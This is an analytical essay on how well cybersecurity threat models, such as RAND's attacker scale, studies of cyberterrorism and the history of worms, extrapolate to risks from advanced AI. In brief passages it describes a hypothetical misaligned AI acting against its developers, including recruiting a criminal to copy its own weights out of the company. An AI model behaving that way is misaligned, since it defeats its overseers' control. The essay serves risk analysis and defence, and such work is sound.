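# How well computer-security threat models extrapolate to advanced AI risk

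## What a threat model is, and what it means to extrapolate one

A threat model describes who might attack a computer system, what they want, how they could get in, and which attacks the system's defences would stop. Security engineers write one before they choose defences, because no system can withstand every attacker. Since the 1990s, analysts have also built threat models on a larger scale, covering attacks on states through their computer networks and terrorists who use computers. People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often reason from this older work, borrowing its vocabulary, its way of ranking attackers and its history of attacks. Whether that reasoning is sound depends on what the older models assumed about attackers and defenders, and on how many of those assumptions still hold for advanced AI.

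### The security engineer's threat model

At minimum, a threat model names the attackers, their capabilities and their objective, as Rescorla (2026) defines it in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) also require it to state what a system guarantees, against which threats and under what conditions, and what it does not guarantee. They consider these "negative guarantees" no less important than the positive ones. Anyone who thinks of a new threat should be able to check the threat model to see whether the system's makers claim to stop it. They argue that nobody can certify a system as secure in general, only against particular threats in a particular setting.

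Suppose a hospital wants to protect its patient records from a criminal gang that breaks into networks, encrypts the files and sells the owner the key. The records are the asset, and the hospital must keep outsiders from reading them, notice if anyone alters them, and let doctors open them at any hour. The adversary is a group of perhaps ten experienced criminals who want money and have a few months to work. They might get in with a password that an employee gives away, through an outdated server, or through the connection an outside supplier uses for maintenance. The hospital responds with a second login check, a deadline for updates and tight limits on the supplier's access. It also keeps a copy of the records off the network, from which staff can restore everything in two days.

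The hospital's promises do not cover a foreign intelligence service, which could spend years on an attack, or a clerk who uses a valid password to look up a neighbour's file. They also do not cover the two days of restoration, when the wards will be working on paper.

The hospital also relies on an assumption that isn't listed among its defences, which is that the gang wants to be paid and so has a reason to leave the records recoverable. If the hospital goes through five years of such attacks without permanently losing a file, that is partly because of the backups and partly because of the gang's greed. An attacker who only wanted patients to suffer would face the same backups but have no reason to keep a key, so those five years are little evidence of how the hospital would fare against that attacker. Hall and colleagues want assumptions written down so that when one proves false, engineers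 can quickly find and discard the designs that relied on it.

### The same phrase in AI policy

People who write about AI policy use "threat model" differently, to mean a path from what an AI system can do to the harm that might follow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes threat modelling for misuse as working out realistic ways people could do severe harm with the most capable AI systems, and how much damage to expect. The developer then knows which capabilities to test for. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives two examples: AI helps security experts build weapons that only states could build before, or it lets programmers with no security background create automated attack tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that starts instead with a list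 of catastrophic outcomes and uses "threat modelling" to find the steps that could lead to each.

Researchers who worry about AI systems with aims of their own use the phrase even more broadly. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah builds a threat model from a "development model" of how people come to build powerful AI and a "risk model" of how that AI leads to existential catastrophe. Neither part includes a system to be defended, except perhaps the world as a whole.

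In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the research group GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) use "threat model" in much the same sense as "risk model", to mean an orderly explanation of the steps by which a capability might lead to harm, together with the size and probability of that harm. They note that cybersecurity typically uses the term for the adversaries, attack paths and defences relevant to a given target. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), uses "risk modelling" instead, because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. This usage is clearer because it reserves "threat model" for a description of a system under defence and uses "risk model" for a description of a route to harm.

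Confusing the two senses can give an official false comfort. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, published a study of how AI companies can prevent the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its abilities. The study lists 38 ways an attacker could get the weights and defines five security levels, each meant to hold off a stronger class of attacker. Suppose a company tells a parliamentary committee that its threat model covers organised criminals and that it has reached the third level. This may be true in the engineer's sense, because a well-funded gang would probably fail to steal the weights. A committee member who hears it in the policy sense will conclude that gangs cannot use the model to hurt people. But a gang that can open an account doesn't need to steal the weights, and the study explicitly excludes misuse of legitimate access from its scope.

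The gap is widest when a company publishes its weights for anyone to download. RAND observes that securing particular copies then no longer has any value, so a threat model of weight theft no longer includes anything to protect. But a risk model of the same release must cover more than before, because every gang can now run the system without supervision.

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, distinguish attacks with an "effect on model" from attacks with an "effect on world". Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, traces the confusion between the two to an older division between security engineers, who protect a system from its surroundings, and safety engineers, who keep the system from harming them. Khlaaf concludes that safety methods may suit the harms an AI model causes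 better than threat modelling does, and warns that borrowed security terms can give a false sense of safety. The warning is fair, but it applies less to misuse, which still involves a hostile person whose motive and means are worth analysing as a security engineer would.

### Attacks on states, and terrorists who use computers

The older work that AI writers draw on falls into two families. One covers attacks on states, a group of activities with little in common beyond the use of a network. Halstead and Righetti's examples illustrate the range. China's 2015 theft of files from the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed security-clearance data on millions of Americans, was espionage. Stuxnet, a worm (malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself) aimed at Iran's nuclear centrifuges, was sabotage. Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian power grid disrupted critical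 infrastructure, the systems such as power, water, hospitals and transport whose failure endangers a society.

Espionage and sabotage call for different threat models because a spy does best when the target keeps running and nobody notices anything, while a saboteur needs to break something. Evidence that a state has read another state's files for years shows that it can get in and stay in, but not whether it could or would sabotage the other state's systems. The public record is also incomplete. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, so a count of known attacks will be too low and will miss the most skilled attackers most often.

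The other family deals with terrorists, for whom a computer can be a weapon, a target or an ordinary tool. It is a weapon when a group breaks into the controls of a water plant to harm the people who drink the water. It is a target when a group bombs a data centre. It is an ordinary tool when a group uses it to make propaganda, find recruits, raise money or plan attacks with guns or explosives. Cyberterrorism usually means a politically motivated attack through computers that is meant to intimidate a society or a government, so it covers only the first role. Stricter definitions also require violence or severe damage.

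Warnings go wrong when they treat evidence about one role as evidence about another. A busy propaganda channel shows that a group has video editors, but it is poor evidence that the group has anyone who understands industrial control systems. Warnings about AI can go wrong in the same way. A group that translates its leaflets with a chatbot is misusing AI, but doing so doesn't make it any more capable of attacking a water plant.

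### Misuse, loss of control and the size of a catastrophe

Warnings about AI also come in two kinds. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts in ways its developers and operators did not intend and cannot stop. Shah and colleagues draw a similar line by asking who the adversary is. The adversary in misuse is the user, who instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, while in what they call misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. They consider systems that match or exceed the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

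The line can blur, as in Shah and colleagues' example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company. They also recognise harm without any adversary, such as when an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. They set such mistakes aside because they think ordinary safety engineering handles them well. A threat model would have missed these mistakes anyway, because a threat-based approach covers only adversaries, as Ee and colleagues point out.

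Both families of warning use "catastrophe" or similar terms for events of very different size. Shah and colleagues write of "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin sets a far higher bar of "existential catastrophe", in which humanity irreversibly loses its long-term potential. Examples include extinction and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Shah's threat models for alignment also end in existential catastrophe. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* uses the term "systemic risk" and treats a harm as more worrying if it unfolds quickly, triggers other harms or is hard to reverse, but it sets no threshold in money or deaths.

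Halstead and Righetti note that California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. They estimate that NotPetya, a worm that Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, cost about $10 billion. Nobody would call NotPetya existential, but it cost ten times California's threshold and a tenth of OpenAI's.

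Past computer attacks include events as large as the smallest of these catastrophes, so we can test claims about catastrophes of that size fairly directly. No past attack resembles the largest, so claims about those have to rest on an argument about how a familiar kind of attack would grow. Martin gives one such argument as a story. Hackers backed by a rogue state release an adaptive virus against an enemy's financial services. It spreads through AI systems embedded in banking, health care and defence, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money. Martin files the story under "decay", a category he rates as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because most of its scenarios offer no obvious path from breakdown to existential catastrophe. The ratings are intuitive first guesses, as Martin says, but he set out to imagine how a computer virus could end civilisation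 and still had trouble describing how it would.

### How analysts grade attackers

A threat model has to specify how strong the adversary is, and many writers on AI now use a scale from the RAND study for this. The scale has five levels of "operational capacity", each defined by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind a single operation. The levels are cumulative, so a state that can mount the most demanding operation can also mount all the less demanding ones. Halstead and Righetti used the scale to rank actors by the highest level each can reach, and asked a small group of experts and forecasters how many actors there are at each level.

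| Level | People and time | Budget | Typical actor | Estimated number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal group, well-resourced terrorist organisation | 100 to 1,000 |
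| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading cyber state such as North Korea or Iran | 10 to 50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The gang in the hospital example belongs at OC3. The "non-state external threats" in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* are very close to that level. They are comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A research organisation's rough scale thus entered European rules within about a year.

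RAND acknowledges that the scale is a simplification. It combines funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access to the target into one number, and its levels mark points on a continuum. OC3 alone includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, who have quite different goals. The scale measures an attacker's capability but not willingness, the probability that an actor able to launch an attack would do so.

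Ranking attackers by a single number works well as long as money, people and skill rise together, as they mostly have, but AI could raise skill without the other two. Analysts use the word "uplift" for the increase in what an actor can do with an AI system compared with what it could do without one. Uplift may not move an actor up a whole row of the table. A lone hacker with a very good AI system might gain the programming skill of an OC4 team but none of its legal cover, its spies or its power to intercept communications. An AI system acting without human direction fits the table even less well, since the table counts people and months.

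### The test for extrapolation

To extrapolate a threat model is to apply its conclusion to a case its makers did not have in mind. AI can create such a case by replacing the attacker's tools or the attacker. It is already well on the way to replacing the tools. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, states that leading AI models can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems, from finding a flaw to building an exploit for it. It concludes that these models are "fundamentally changing the cyber-threat landscape". That may well be right, but it does not establish which earlier conclusions no longer hold.

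A threat model is a conclusion based on premises, and it extrapolates only if each premise stays true when AI replaces the tool or the attacker. If a premise fails, the conclusion may still be correct, but someone has to give another reason for it.

Engineers have already had to adapt threat modelling to AI once. According to Microsoft, threat modelling developed around deterministic software, with known code paths and predictable outputs, whereas a generative AI system can respond to the same input differently each time. Engineers kept the method but replaced the premise that software behaves predictably. Rescorla reports that best practice is now to assume that the AI model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do.

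Threat models of state attack and of cyberterrorism share seven premises. Two of them support the warnings, which are exaggerated if nobody wants the harm or if a break-in rarely leads to large-scale damage. The other five are reasons for calm, and the danger grows if AI makes any of them false.

1. Someone wants the harm. The hospital's gang has a motive, and a criminal who adds AI to the toolkit keeps the same one. An AI system might do harm on the way to some other goal, or through a flaw in its training, with no wish for the harm at all.
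2. Lack of skill holds them back. Far more people would like to do serious damage by computer than know how, and Halstead and Righetti's study of worms asks what happens when AI supplies the missing skill.
3. Capable states hold back. The few governments at the top of RAND's scale could do great damage in peacetime, and have seldom chosen to.
4. Access to computers becomes large-scale damage. An intruder who controls a machine still has to turn that control into closed hospitals, dark cities or deaths, and warnings tend to treat this step as short.
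5. Defenders can repair what attackers find. Once a flaw comes to light, its maker writes a fix and owners install it, ideally before most attackers can make use of it.
6. The attacker is an identifiable outsider. Walls and passwords face outwards, and punishment depends on attribution, which means establishing who was responsible. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* already counts AI models among "insider threats", in the same entry as disgruntled employees and industrial spies.
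7. Failures are survivable and teach. The hospital that spends two days on paper restores its records, finds the server that nobody updated and does better next time. Security has improved in this way for decades, and it can go on doing so only while each failure leaves people able to learn from it.

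## Motive: would terrorists who could attack by computer do so?

The usual warning about cyberterrorism is an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Modern societies depend on computers for power, water, money and transport, and those computers have flaws.
2. The tools for exploiting the flaws are cheap and easy to find.
3. Terrorists want to do these societies as much damage as they can.
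4. So terrorists will sooner or later use the tools to cause a disaster.

By 2000 the argument was common in Washington. The Congressional Research Service (2000) noted that the media often warned of cyberterrorists waiting for the right moment to bring down US power, transport or communications grids. Senator Bob Bennett told a hearing that February that cyberattacks on American defence and industrial facilities were as real and dangerous as any conventional threat.

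The first two premises had good evidence behind them. *Testimony before the Special Oversight Panel on Terrorism* (Denning, 2000) describes a 1997 Defense Department exercise called Eligible Receiver. The participants found weaknesses in the power grid and the emergency telephone system that an adversary could exploit with tools available to anyone on the internet. They didn't attack either system, but they concluded that they could have disrupted both.

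The third premise is true of some terrorists, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Terrorists still have to choose a method, and a group that can attack a power grid by computer can usually also buy a truck and fill it with explosives. The argument needs a further premise, that terrorists would prefer this kind of damage, done by computer, to the alternatives. Denning, a computer scientist then at Georgetown University, had already pointed out this gap in a lecture recorded in the Carnegie Endowment's *Information Warfare and Cyberterrorism* (1999). She said that vulnerabilities are everywhere and may be inevitable, but that real threats of cyberterrorism are far fewer.

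### What counts as cyberterrorism

Whether the predicted attack has ever happened depends on how cyberterrorism is defined. Denning's definition, one of the stricter ones, requires an unlawful attack or threat meant to intimidate or coerce a government or its people for political or social ends. It also requires violence against people or property, or at least enough harm to cause fear. Her examples include deaths, explosions, plane crashes, contaminated water and severe economic loss. She excludes attacks that disrupt nonessential services or are mainly a costly nuisance.

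Suppose a group replaces a ministry's home page with an anti-war slogan. The purpose is political, but the ministry restores the page within hours and nobody is frightened, so this is protest or vandalism. A criminal gang that encrypts a hospital's files and demands payment can do far more harm. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, surgeons cancel operations and a patient may die. But the gang wants money, so under Denning's definition this is extortion. The same attack would probably be cyberterrorism if the attackers demanded the release of prisoners instead of money.

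If a group took over the controls of a dam, flooded the valley below and threatened to do it again unless the government withdrew its troops from a disputed province, the attack would meet Denning's definition in both purpose and harm. It would not be terrorism if a dismissed engineer opened the same gates out of spite, even though just as many people would drown.

Other writers count nonviolent attacks as cyberterrorism. Nelson, Choi and colleagues (1999), in *Cyberterror*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, define it as the unlawful destruction or disruption of digital property to intimidate or coerce governments or societies for political, religious or ideological goals. They dropped the requirement of violence because they thought computer attacks had little ability to produce it. As a precedent, they cited Colombian rebels' 77 bombings of a multinational oil pipeline in 1998,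 which the US State Department counted as international terrorism although they mostly destroyed property.

The choice of definition affects how many attacks are counted. In May 1998 a group calling itself the Internet Black Tigers, supposedly an offshoot of Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, flooded the Sri Lankan government's email servers. This might be cyberterrorism under the wider definition, but it falls well short of Denning's stricter one. A forecaster who counts incidents by the wider definition but assumes the damage implied by the stricter one will predict too many disasters.

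Nelson and colleagues also separate attacks from "cyberterror support", in which terrorists use computers unlawfully to help with some other act. In an example from Denning's testimony, the Provisional Irish Republican Army hired hackers to find the home addresses of police and intelligence officers. It used the addresses to plan the killing of those officers in a single night if the British government refused its terms for a ceasefire. The hacking helped with the planning, but the killers would have used guns and bombs.

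### The demand side

Five American military officers wrote *Cyberterror* to help intelligence agencies decide which groups to watch. John Arquilla, who supervised the project, complained in the foreword that earlier assessments all listed the ways society depended on networks and assumed that the means of attack were easily available, but neglected what he called the "demand side", meaning a terrorist group's reasons for wanting such a capability at all.

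The officers first asked why nobody had used computer attack tools for a strategic attack on the United States if the tools were as powerful and easy to use as people said. Even during the Kosovo war of 1999, when NATO was bombing Serbia, the most serious computer attacks defaced web pages and blocked email servers. Either the tools were not good enough, or a strategic attack required more than having them and wanting to do harm.

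Nelson and colleagues defined three levels of capability to find out what a group would need. They judged a group by its technical skill, its ability to analyse a target, and its organisation, which includes planning an operation and keeping members' training up to date.

| Level | What the group can do | How it chooses a target | Expected time to reach it from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-unstructured | Break into single systems with tools that other people wrote | Looks for systems that its tools happen to fit | Up to six months |
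| Advanced-structured | Attack several systems or networks one after another, and adapt or write basic tools | Picks a target, studies it and finds the right tool | Two to four years |
| Complex-coordinated | Attack many differently built networks at once and cause mass disruption | Works out how systems depend on each other and what will fail next | Six to ten years |

A group that learns very quickly might reach the middle level in one year and the highest in two, but those minimums cover only the technical study. The longer estimates include time to practice all three kinds of skill.

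The officers then asked which level each of five types of terrorist group would want, regardless of whether the group could reach it. They expected only religious groups to seek the highest level, because these groups had been the most willing to kill indiscriminately. Mass disruption fit that record, but a petty attack that required no sacrifice did not.

The officers thought the most immediate threat came from groups devoted to a single issue, which they called "New Age" terrorists. Their main example was the Animal Liberation Front, which sabotaged companies that experimented on animals. Such a group wanted to put a company out of business, so disruption could serve it as well as destruction could. Its members lived in countries full of computers, and some reportedly studied computer science. But the group had no use for an attack on a whole country, so the officers expected it to stop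 at the middle level.

Ethnic separatists also have reasons to stop there. They need the sympathy of their own people and of foreign governments, and they could lose both through an attack with unpredictable effects. Separatists who live near the target will also usually find a bomb simpler. Computer attacks make more sense for a movement in exile, which can't easily reach the railway or power station it wants to hit.

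Whether revolutionaries wanted to attack computers depended on what computers stood for. Italy's Red Brigades declared in 1978 that computers were a tool of American multinationals and the "highest profile target". Nelson and colleagues cite a count of 57 attacks on computer facilities between 1978 and 1988, just over half of them in Italy. By 1999 ordinary people owned computers and revolutionaries ran websites, so bringing down the network would have hurt their own side. The officers expected revolutionaries to want the middle level, where they could keep some control over the effects.

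Far-right extremists seemed likely to want the lowest level at most. Violence gave them a feeling of dominance over people they despised, which an attack from a distance would not provide. They also used the internet heavily for propaganda and selling survival gear.

Finally, hackers had the skill but little reason to use it for terrorism. They needed the network to stay up, they were bad at keeping secrets, and they tended to cooperate with the police once arrested. When one hacker group called for a computer war on countries with poor human-rights records, other groups talked it out of it.

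### Why a group might decline

Much of the study concerns the drawbacks of computer attacks that a terrorist leader would weigh. Bombs and kidnappings still worked, and many targets were poorly guarded. A tool for breaking into computers can stop working as soon as the defender changes the software, so a group might spend years developing one that was obsolete by the time it was ready. Nobody could be sure that disruption would frighten people, because storms, accidents and operators' mistakes regularly bring down parts of the power and telephone networks, and people find ways to cope.

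Taking up computer attacks would also cause trouble inside the group. Underground organisations demand conformity and tend to repeat what has worked before. A new computer cell would compete with the bombers for money, and if it failed to shut down a telephone exchange on time, members of another cell might be caught or killed. Nelson and colleagues thought a group would seldom make such a change unless someone influential championed it.

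The officers inferred all this from what terrorists had done with other weapons. They had no records of groups debating whether to take up hacking, and they left out American domestic groups and insiders. Their reasoning is persuasive about why a particular group would hesitate, but it is weaker as a forecast because they couldn't say how much cheaper or more reliable hacking would have to become before the group stopped hesitating.

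### What happened next

Denning reported the study's findings to Congress and reached a similar view. She said many hackers knew how to attack computer systems but generally lacked the motive to cause violence or severe harm, while terrorists had the motive for violence but seemed to lack the ability, or the wish, to do that much damage by computer. Computer attacks might appeal to terrorists because they could be carried out from a distance and perhaps anonymously, without handling explosives or dying, and would attract press coverage. But the effects would be hard to control, and an attack that injured no one would be less dramatic. For the time being, she said, the truck bomb was a much greater threat than the "logic bomb", hidden code that does damage when some condition is met.

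Her 2006 review again found no attack that met her definition. She returned to the question in a 2011 essay for the Social Science Research Council, ten years after the September 11 attacks. No terrorist group, she wrote, had shown much capability for using cyberspace to cause terror, or much interest in it.

There had been plenty of politically motivated hacking. Soon after the 2001 attacks, a Pakistani group called G-Force announced an "Al-Qaeda Alliance" on a website it had broken into and promised to pass secret data to al-Qaeda. It then declared on another site that its members were not cyberterrorists and wanted only peace, and asked the media not to portray them badly. In 2006, Islamic hackers defaced thousands of Danish websites after a Danish newspaper printed cartoons of the Prophet Mohammed.

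Jihadists' plans for more damaging attacks were feeble. One proposed disabling every electronic network in the world for a day, with no idea of what that would involve. Another wanted to attack the enemy's "data flow charts" but admitted to knowing nothing about them. In late 2010 someone on a prominent jihadist forum called for attacks on industrial control systems and said they could black out American cities, but gave no details of how to carry one out. *Inspire*, al-Qaeda's English-language magazine, taught readers how to make bombs in a kitchen but not how to hack. Denning concluded in the SSRC essay that terrorists still preferred bombs to computer attacks.

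Attackers had meanwhile shown that they could cause physical harm by computer. Someone derailed four trams in Poland in 2008, injuring a dozen passengers, and the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. Terrorists therefore had examples to copy, but as late as 2026 Halstead and Righetti knew of no terrorist group that had released a significant worm that destroyed data.

This record is evidence against the alarmed writers of the 1990s and, to a lesser extent, against the sceptics in Monterey. Nelson and colleagues expected most types of terrorist group to seek at least the middle level, and religious groups to seek the highest. A religious group that began work when the study appeared in 1999 should have reached the highest level by 2009 at the latest, but Denning's 2011 account contains no sign that any group had seriously tried. The Monterey officers were right to doubt that an attack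 was near, but they may still have overestimated how much terrorists wanted the ability to carry one out.

The lack of terrorist attacks by computer could reflect either unwillingness or difficulty, and it is hard to tell which from outside. A group that wants to black out a city but expects it to take ten years will not train hackers, and neither will a group that has no wish to do it. If difficulty explains most of the lack of attacks, a technology that cuts ten years to a month could lead to them.

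### When worms were easy

Damaging computer attacks once took little effort, and many people made them. Halstead and Righetti examined 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023, using a dataset compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen occurred between 1999 and 2004, and lone hackers or small-time attackers appear to have launched most of those. ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in 2000 and corrupted people's documents, infected about 50 million systems. By one estimate, it took one person two weeks to write.

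Halstead and Righetti distrust the damage figures in the dataset, which come largely from media sites, company blogs and consultancies. They trust the trend more, because separate evidence confirms that many of the worms infected huge numbers of machines. They attribute the decline in attacks to email filters and regular software updates, which made worms much harder to write from 2003 onwards. If that is right, the attacks stopped because amateurs could no longer manage them, and the amateurs may have remained willing.

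About a quarter of the 17 attacks were clearly for money. Another quarter may have aimed at broad destruction, two clearly aimed at a particular target, and two seem to have been meant mainly to show off the attacker's skill. Nobody knows the motive for nearly a third, although Halstead and Righetti see no obvious way for those attackers to have made money.

This is strong evidence against the idea that hardly anyone wants to cause trouble by computer. But "willing" has a peculiar meaning here. Halstead and Righetti estimate the chance that at least one member of a whole class of attackers would release a data-damaging worm in a given year if able to. They put it at 99 per cent for hobbyist hackers, of whom there are about a million. Suppose that only one hobbyist in 200,000 would do it. The chance that at least one of the million would is then

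1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.3%.

So it can be nearly certain that some member of a class will attack even when almost all of them refrain. If organised groups attacked in the same tiny proportion, the chance that any of 1,000 groups would attack would be about half of one per cent. Terrorists are surely more willing to do harm than the average hobbyist, but we can't tell from the worm record how much more.

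Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey disagreed about willingness to attack. Halstead and Righetti themselves put it at 4 per cent for teams of ten experienced hackers, a class that includes some terrorist organisations as well as criminal gangs. The median answer was 60 per cent among the experts, only four of whom answered, and 90 per cent among the forecasters.

Most of the early worms were also much less harmful than anything a terrorist would want. Only two of the 13 destroyed or corrupted data, and many did their damage by clogging networks with traffic. Being willing to release such a worm is very different from wanting to close hospitals. Criminals can be even more cautious. The gang behind the 2008 worm Conficker gained control of about ten million machines but never used them for a significant attack, because the worm had drawn too much attention.

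The worm outbreaks of 1999 to 2004 provide one piece of evidence about terrorists, and it favours the sceptics. In those years a single person could disrupt millions of computers with a few weeks' work. Al-Qaeda was at the height of its ambition, and other groups were bombing trains and embassies. Nobody has traced a major worm from that period to any of these groups, although several worms' creators remain unknown. Lack of skill is a poor explanation, because amateurs were writing such worms. A better one is that terrorists had little interest in the kind of harm the worms did. The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence about how terrorists would treat an easy way to do something much worse.

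### Aum Shinrikyo and the promise of AI

The AI version of the argument replaces the second premise with the claim that AI will supply the expertise terrorists lack, so the groups that already want mass death will be able to cause it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI would give far greater reach to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

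Aum is about the best evidence for the premise of motive. Its sarin attack killed 12 people and injured 6,000, by Denning's figures. The cult wanted to kill on a large scale and had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its weapons did far less harm than it hoped. The sarin was impure and was released crudely, partly because the cult was hurrying to act before an expected police raid. Its earlier attempts with biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone.

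A capable AI adviser might have caught some of Aum's laboratory errors, but it would have done less about the group's haste or about leaders whom few members dared to contradict. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much of Aum's failure was due to ignorance and how much to bad management, and a single case can't settle that. The case does show that at least one organised group has wanted to commit mass murder.

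The cult's record is much weaker evidence that such a group would choose to attack by computer. In March 2000, Japan's police discovered that the cult had developed the software they used to track 150 of their vehicles, including unmarked cars, and had received secret tracking data on 115 of them. According to Denning, the cult had written software for at least 80 Japanese firms and 10 government agencies, usually as a subcontractor whose identity the customer didn't know. Its programmers could have planted hidden code in any of these systems, but she mentions no resulting attack.

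The cult looks like the missing test case, because it had a murderous history, real skill and access to its enemies' computers. The test is imperfect, though, because the police had arrested the cult's leaders in 1995, and the programmers may have been earning money for a group that had lost the means or the will to attack. Still, the most dangerous group in the literature used chemicals to kill and software to earn money and perhaps to watch the police. This fits the view of Nelson and colleagues, who thought that groups seeking mass casualties would prefer chemical, biological or nuclear weapons because computer attacks came nowhere near causing the same physical harm.

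The largest catastrophes require a rarer motive. In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Kallenborn and Ackerman ask whether terrorists could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Several violent groups have shown an interest in doing so, but their ambitions have always far exceeded their capabilities. The paper describes three routes to existential harm. A direct attack would take extraordinary capability. Terrorists with modest means might sabotage humanity's protection against some other danger or set off a wider breakdown, but either would cause existential harm only in very unusual circumstances. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge existential terrorism extremely unlikely in the near to medium term.

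That judgement depends heavily on what terrorists are able to do, which AI might change. If an AI system made a direct attack feasible for a small group, the low estimate would have to be redone from scratch. The scarcity of people who want to end humanity would still reduce the risk somewhat, but as the arithmetic of the hobbyists shows, that scarcity is reassuring only while few people are able to carry out such an attack.

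### What terrorists are likely to do with AI

So far the clearest cases of terrorists using AI involve conventional weapons. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in what the FBI called an act of terrorism. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. He used AI in place of a search engine or a manual, and terrorists have used bombs for well over a century.

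AI makes hacking easier, but it can also help a group write and translate propaganda, study a target or plan an attack with familiar weapons. If every method becomes easier at once, a leader who preferred bombs before has no obvious reason to change. To switch, terrorists would have to find that AI had improved computer attacks much more than the alternatives, and that those attacks now produced the deaths and fear they wanted.

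AI may well make computer attacks easier for terrorists. The time needed to learn was one of the main obstacles in the 1999 study by Nelson and colleagues, and a group that can hand the technical work to an AI system may not need a training programme, a specialist cell or a patient internal advocate. Without specialists, the group would also avoid most of the internal quarrels that Nelson and colleagues predicted. Their conclusions about demand are therefore less secure than they look, because part of what they measured as unwillingness reflected the time and effort required.

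AI also changes whose motives matter. The study covered organisations, which have supporters to keep and habits to overcome. A lone attacker is free of these constraints and may care more about revenge or notoriety than a political programme. In 2000, Denning warned of "self-recruiting cyberterrorists", people whom no group had trained or sent. The early worm authors were also mostly loners, and there were enough of them to cause a major attack every few months.

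In misuse cases, the assumption that someone wants to cause harm carries over most safely to disruption by individuals. If a million people could release a destructive worm, some of them would, regardless of what al-Qaeda prefers. The assumption also carries over to groups like Aum that want mass death, though there have been few of them and they have looked to other weapons. The claim that organised terrorists are waiting to attack by computer had little support in 1999 and has gained little since. Adding AI to the claim explains how they could attack, but not why they would want to. This evidence about human motives does not apply to an AI system that acts on its own.

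## Skill as the barrier: what follows when a rare capability becomes cheap

Few hobbyists have released a destructive worm in the past 20 years. If some would do so given the chance, something other than goodwill must explain this, and the usual explanation is that they lack the skill. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* (2025) that operations like Stuxnet took years of preparation, skilled people, covert infrastructure and some luck, so only a few serious players have managed them. He offers this as one reason why the cyber catastrophes that politicians predicted have not happened. The few who can do great damage also tend to be calculating about when to do it.

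The difficulty of sophisticated attacks has kept the number of dangerous attackers low, and it has also kept out reckless people. If AI made these attacks easy, more people could carry them out, and the newcomers would probably have less to lose than a government does.

### Counting attackers

A simple formula separates skill from the other things that determine how much harm to expect in a year:

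Expected damage = the sum, over all types of attacker, of N × c × w × D

N is the number of actors of one type, and c is the share of them who can carry out the attack. Of those who can, w is the share who would do it in a given year, and D is the average damage per attack. The formula assumes that each willing and able actor attacks once a year.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. If 0.1 per cent of 1,000 actors are capable of an attack and 1 per cent of those are willing, the expected number of attackers is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. If AI raises the capable share to 25 per cent and the willing share stays the same, the expected number rises to 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 2.5 a year. If each attacker causes $100 million in damage, expected damage rises from $1 million to $250 million a year. But if nobody is willing, expected damage is zero however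 much AI raises the capable share.

Expected damage grew 250-fold in this example, but the chance of at least one attack in a year grew much less, from 1 per cent to about 92 per cent, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. A study that measures the chance of at least one attack will therefore report a smaller effect than a study that counts every attack.

The formula is reliable only if c can change while w and D stay the same. People who spent ten years learning to write attack code often have careers to protect, which newcomers may lack. Newcomers may also be clumsier, which could make their attacks weaker or harder to contain.

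### The part that is hard to make

The most thorough attempt to put real numbers into a calculation like this is the GovAI study of worms by Halstead and Righetti. They consider worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines, and ask how much more damage such worms would do if AI helped more people write what they call elite exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. It counts as elite if it meets four conditions:

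- It infects a machine without the user doing anything.
- It lets the attacker run code on the machine from a distance.
- It gains an administrator's control or more.
- It works on more than 10 million systems.

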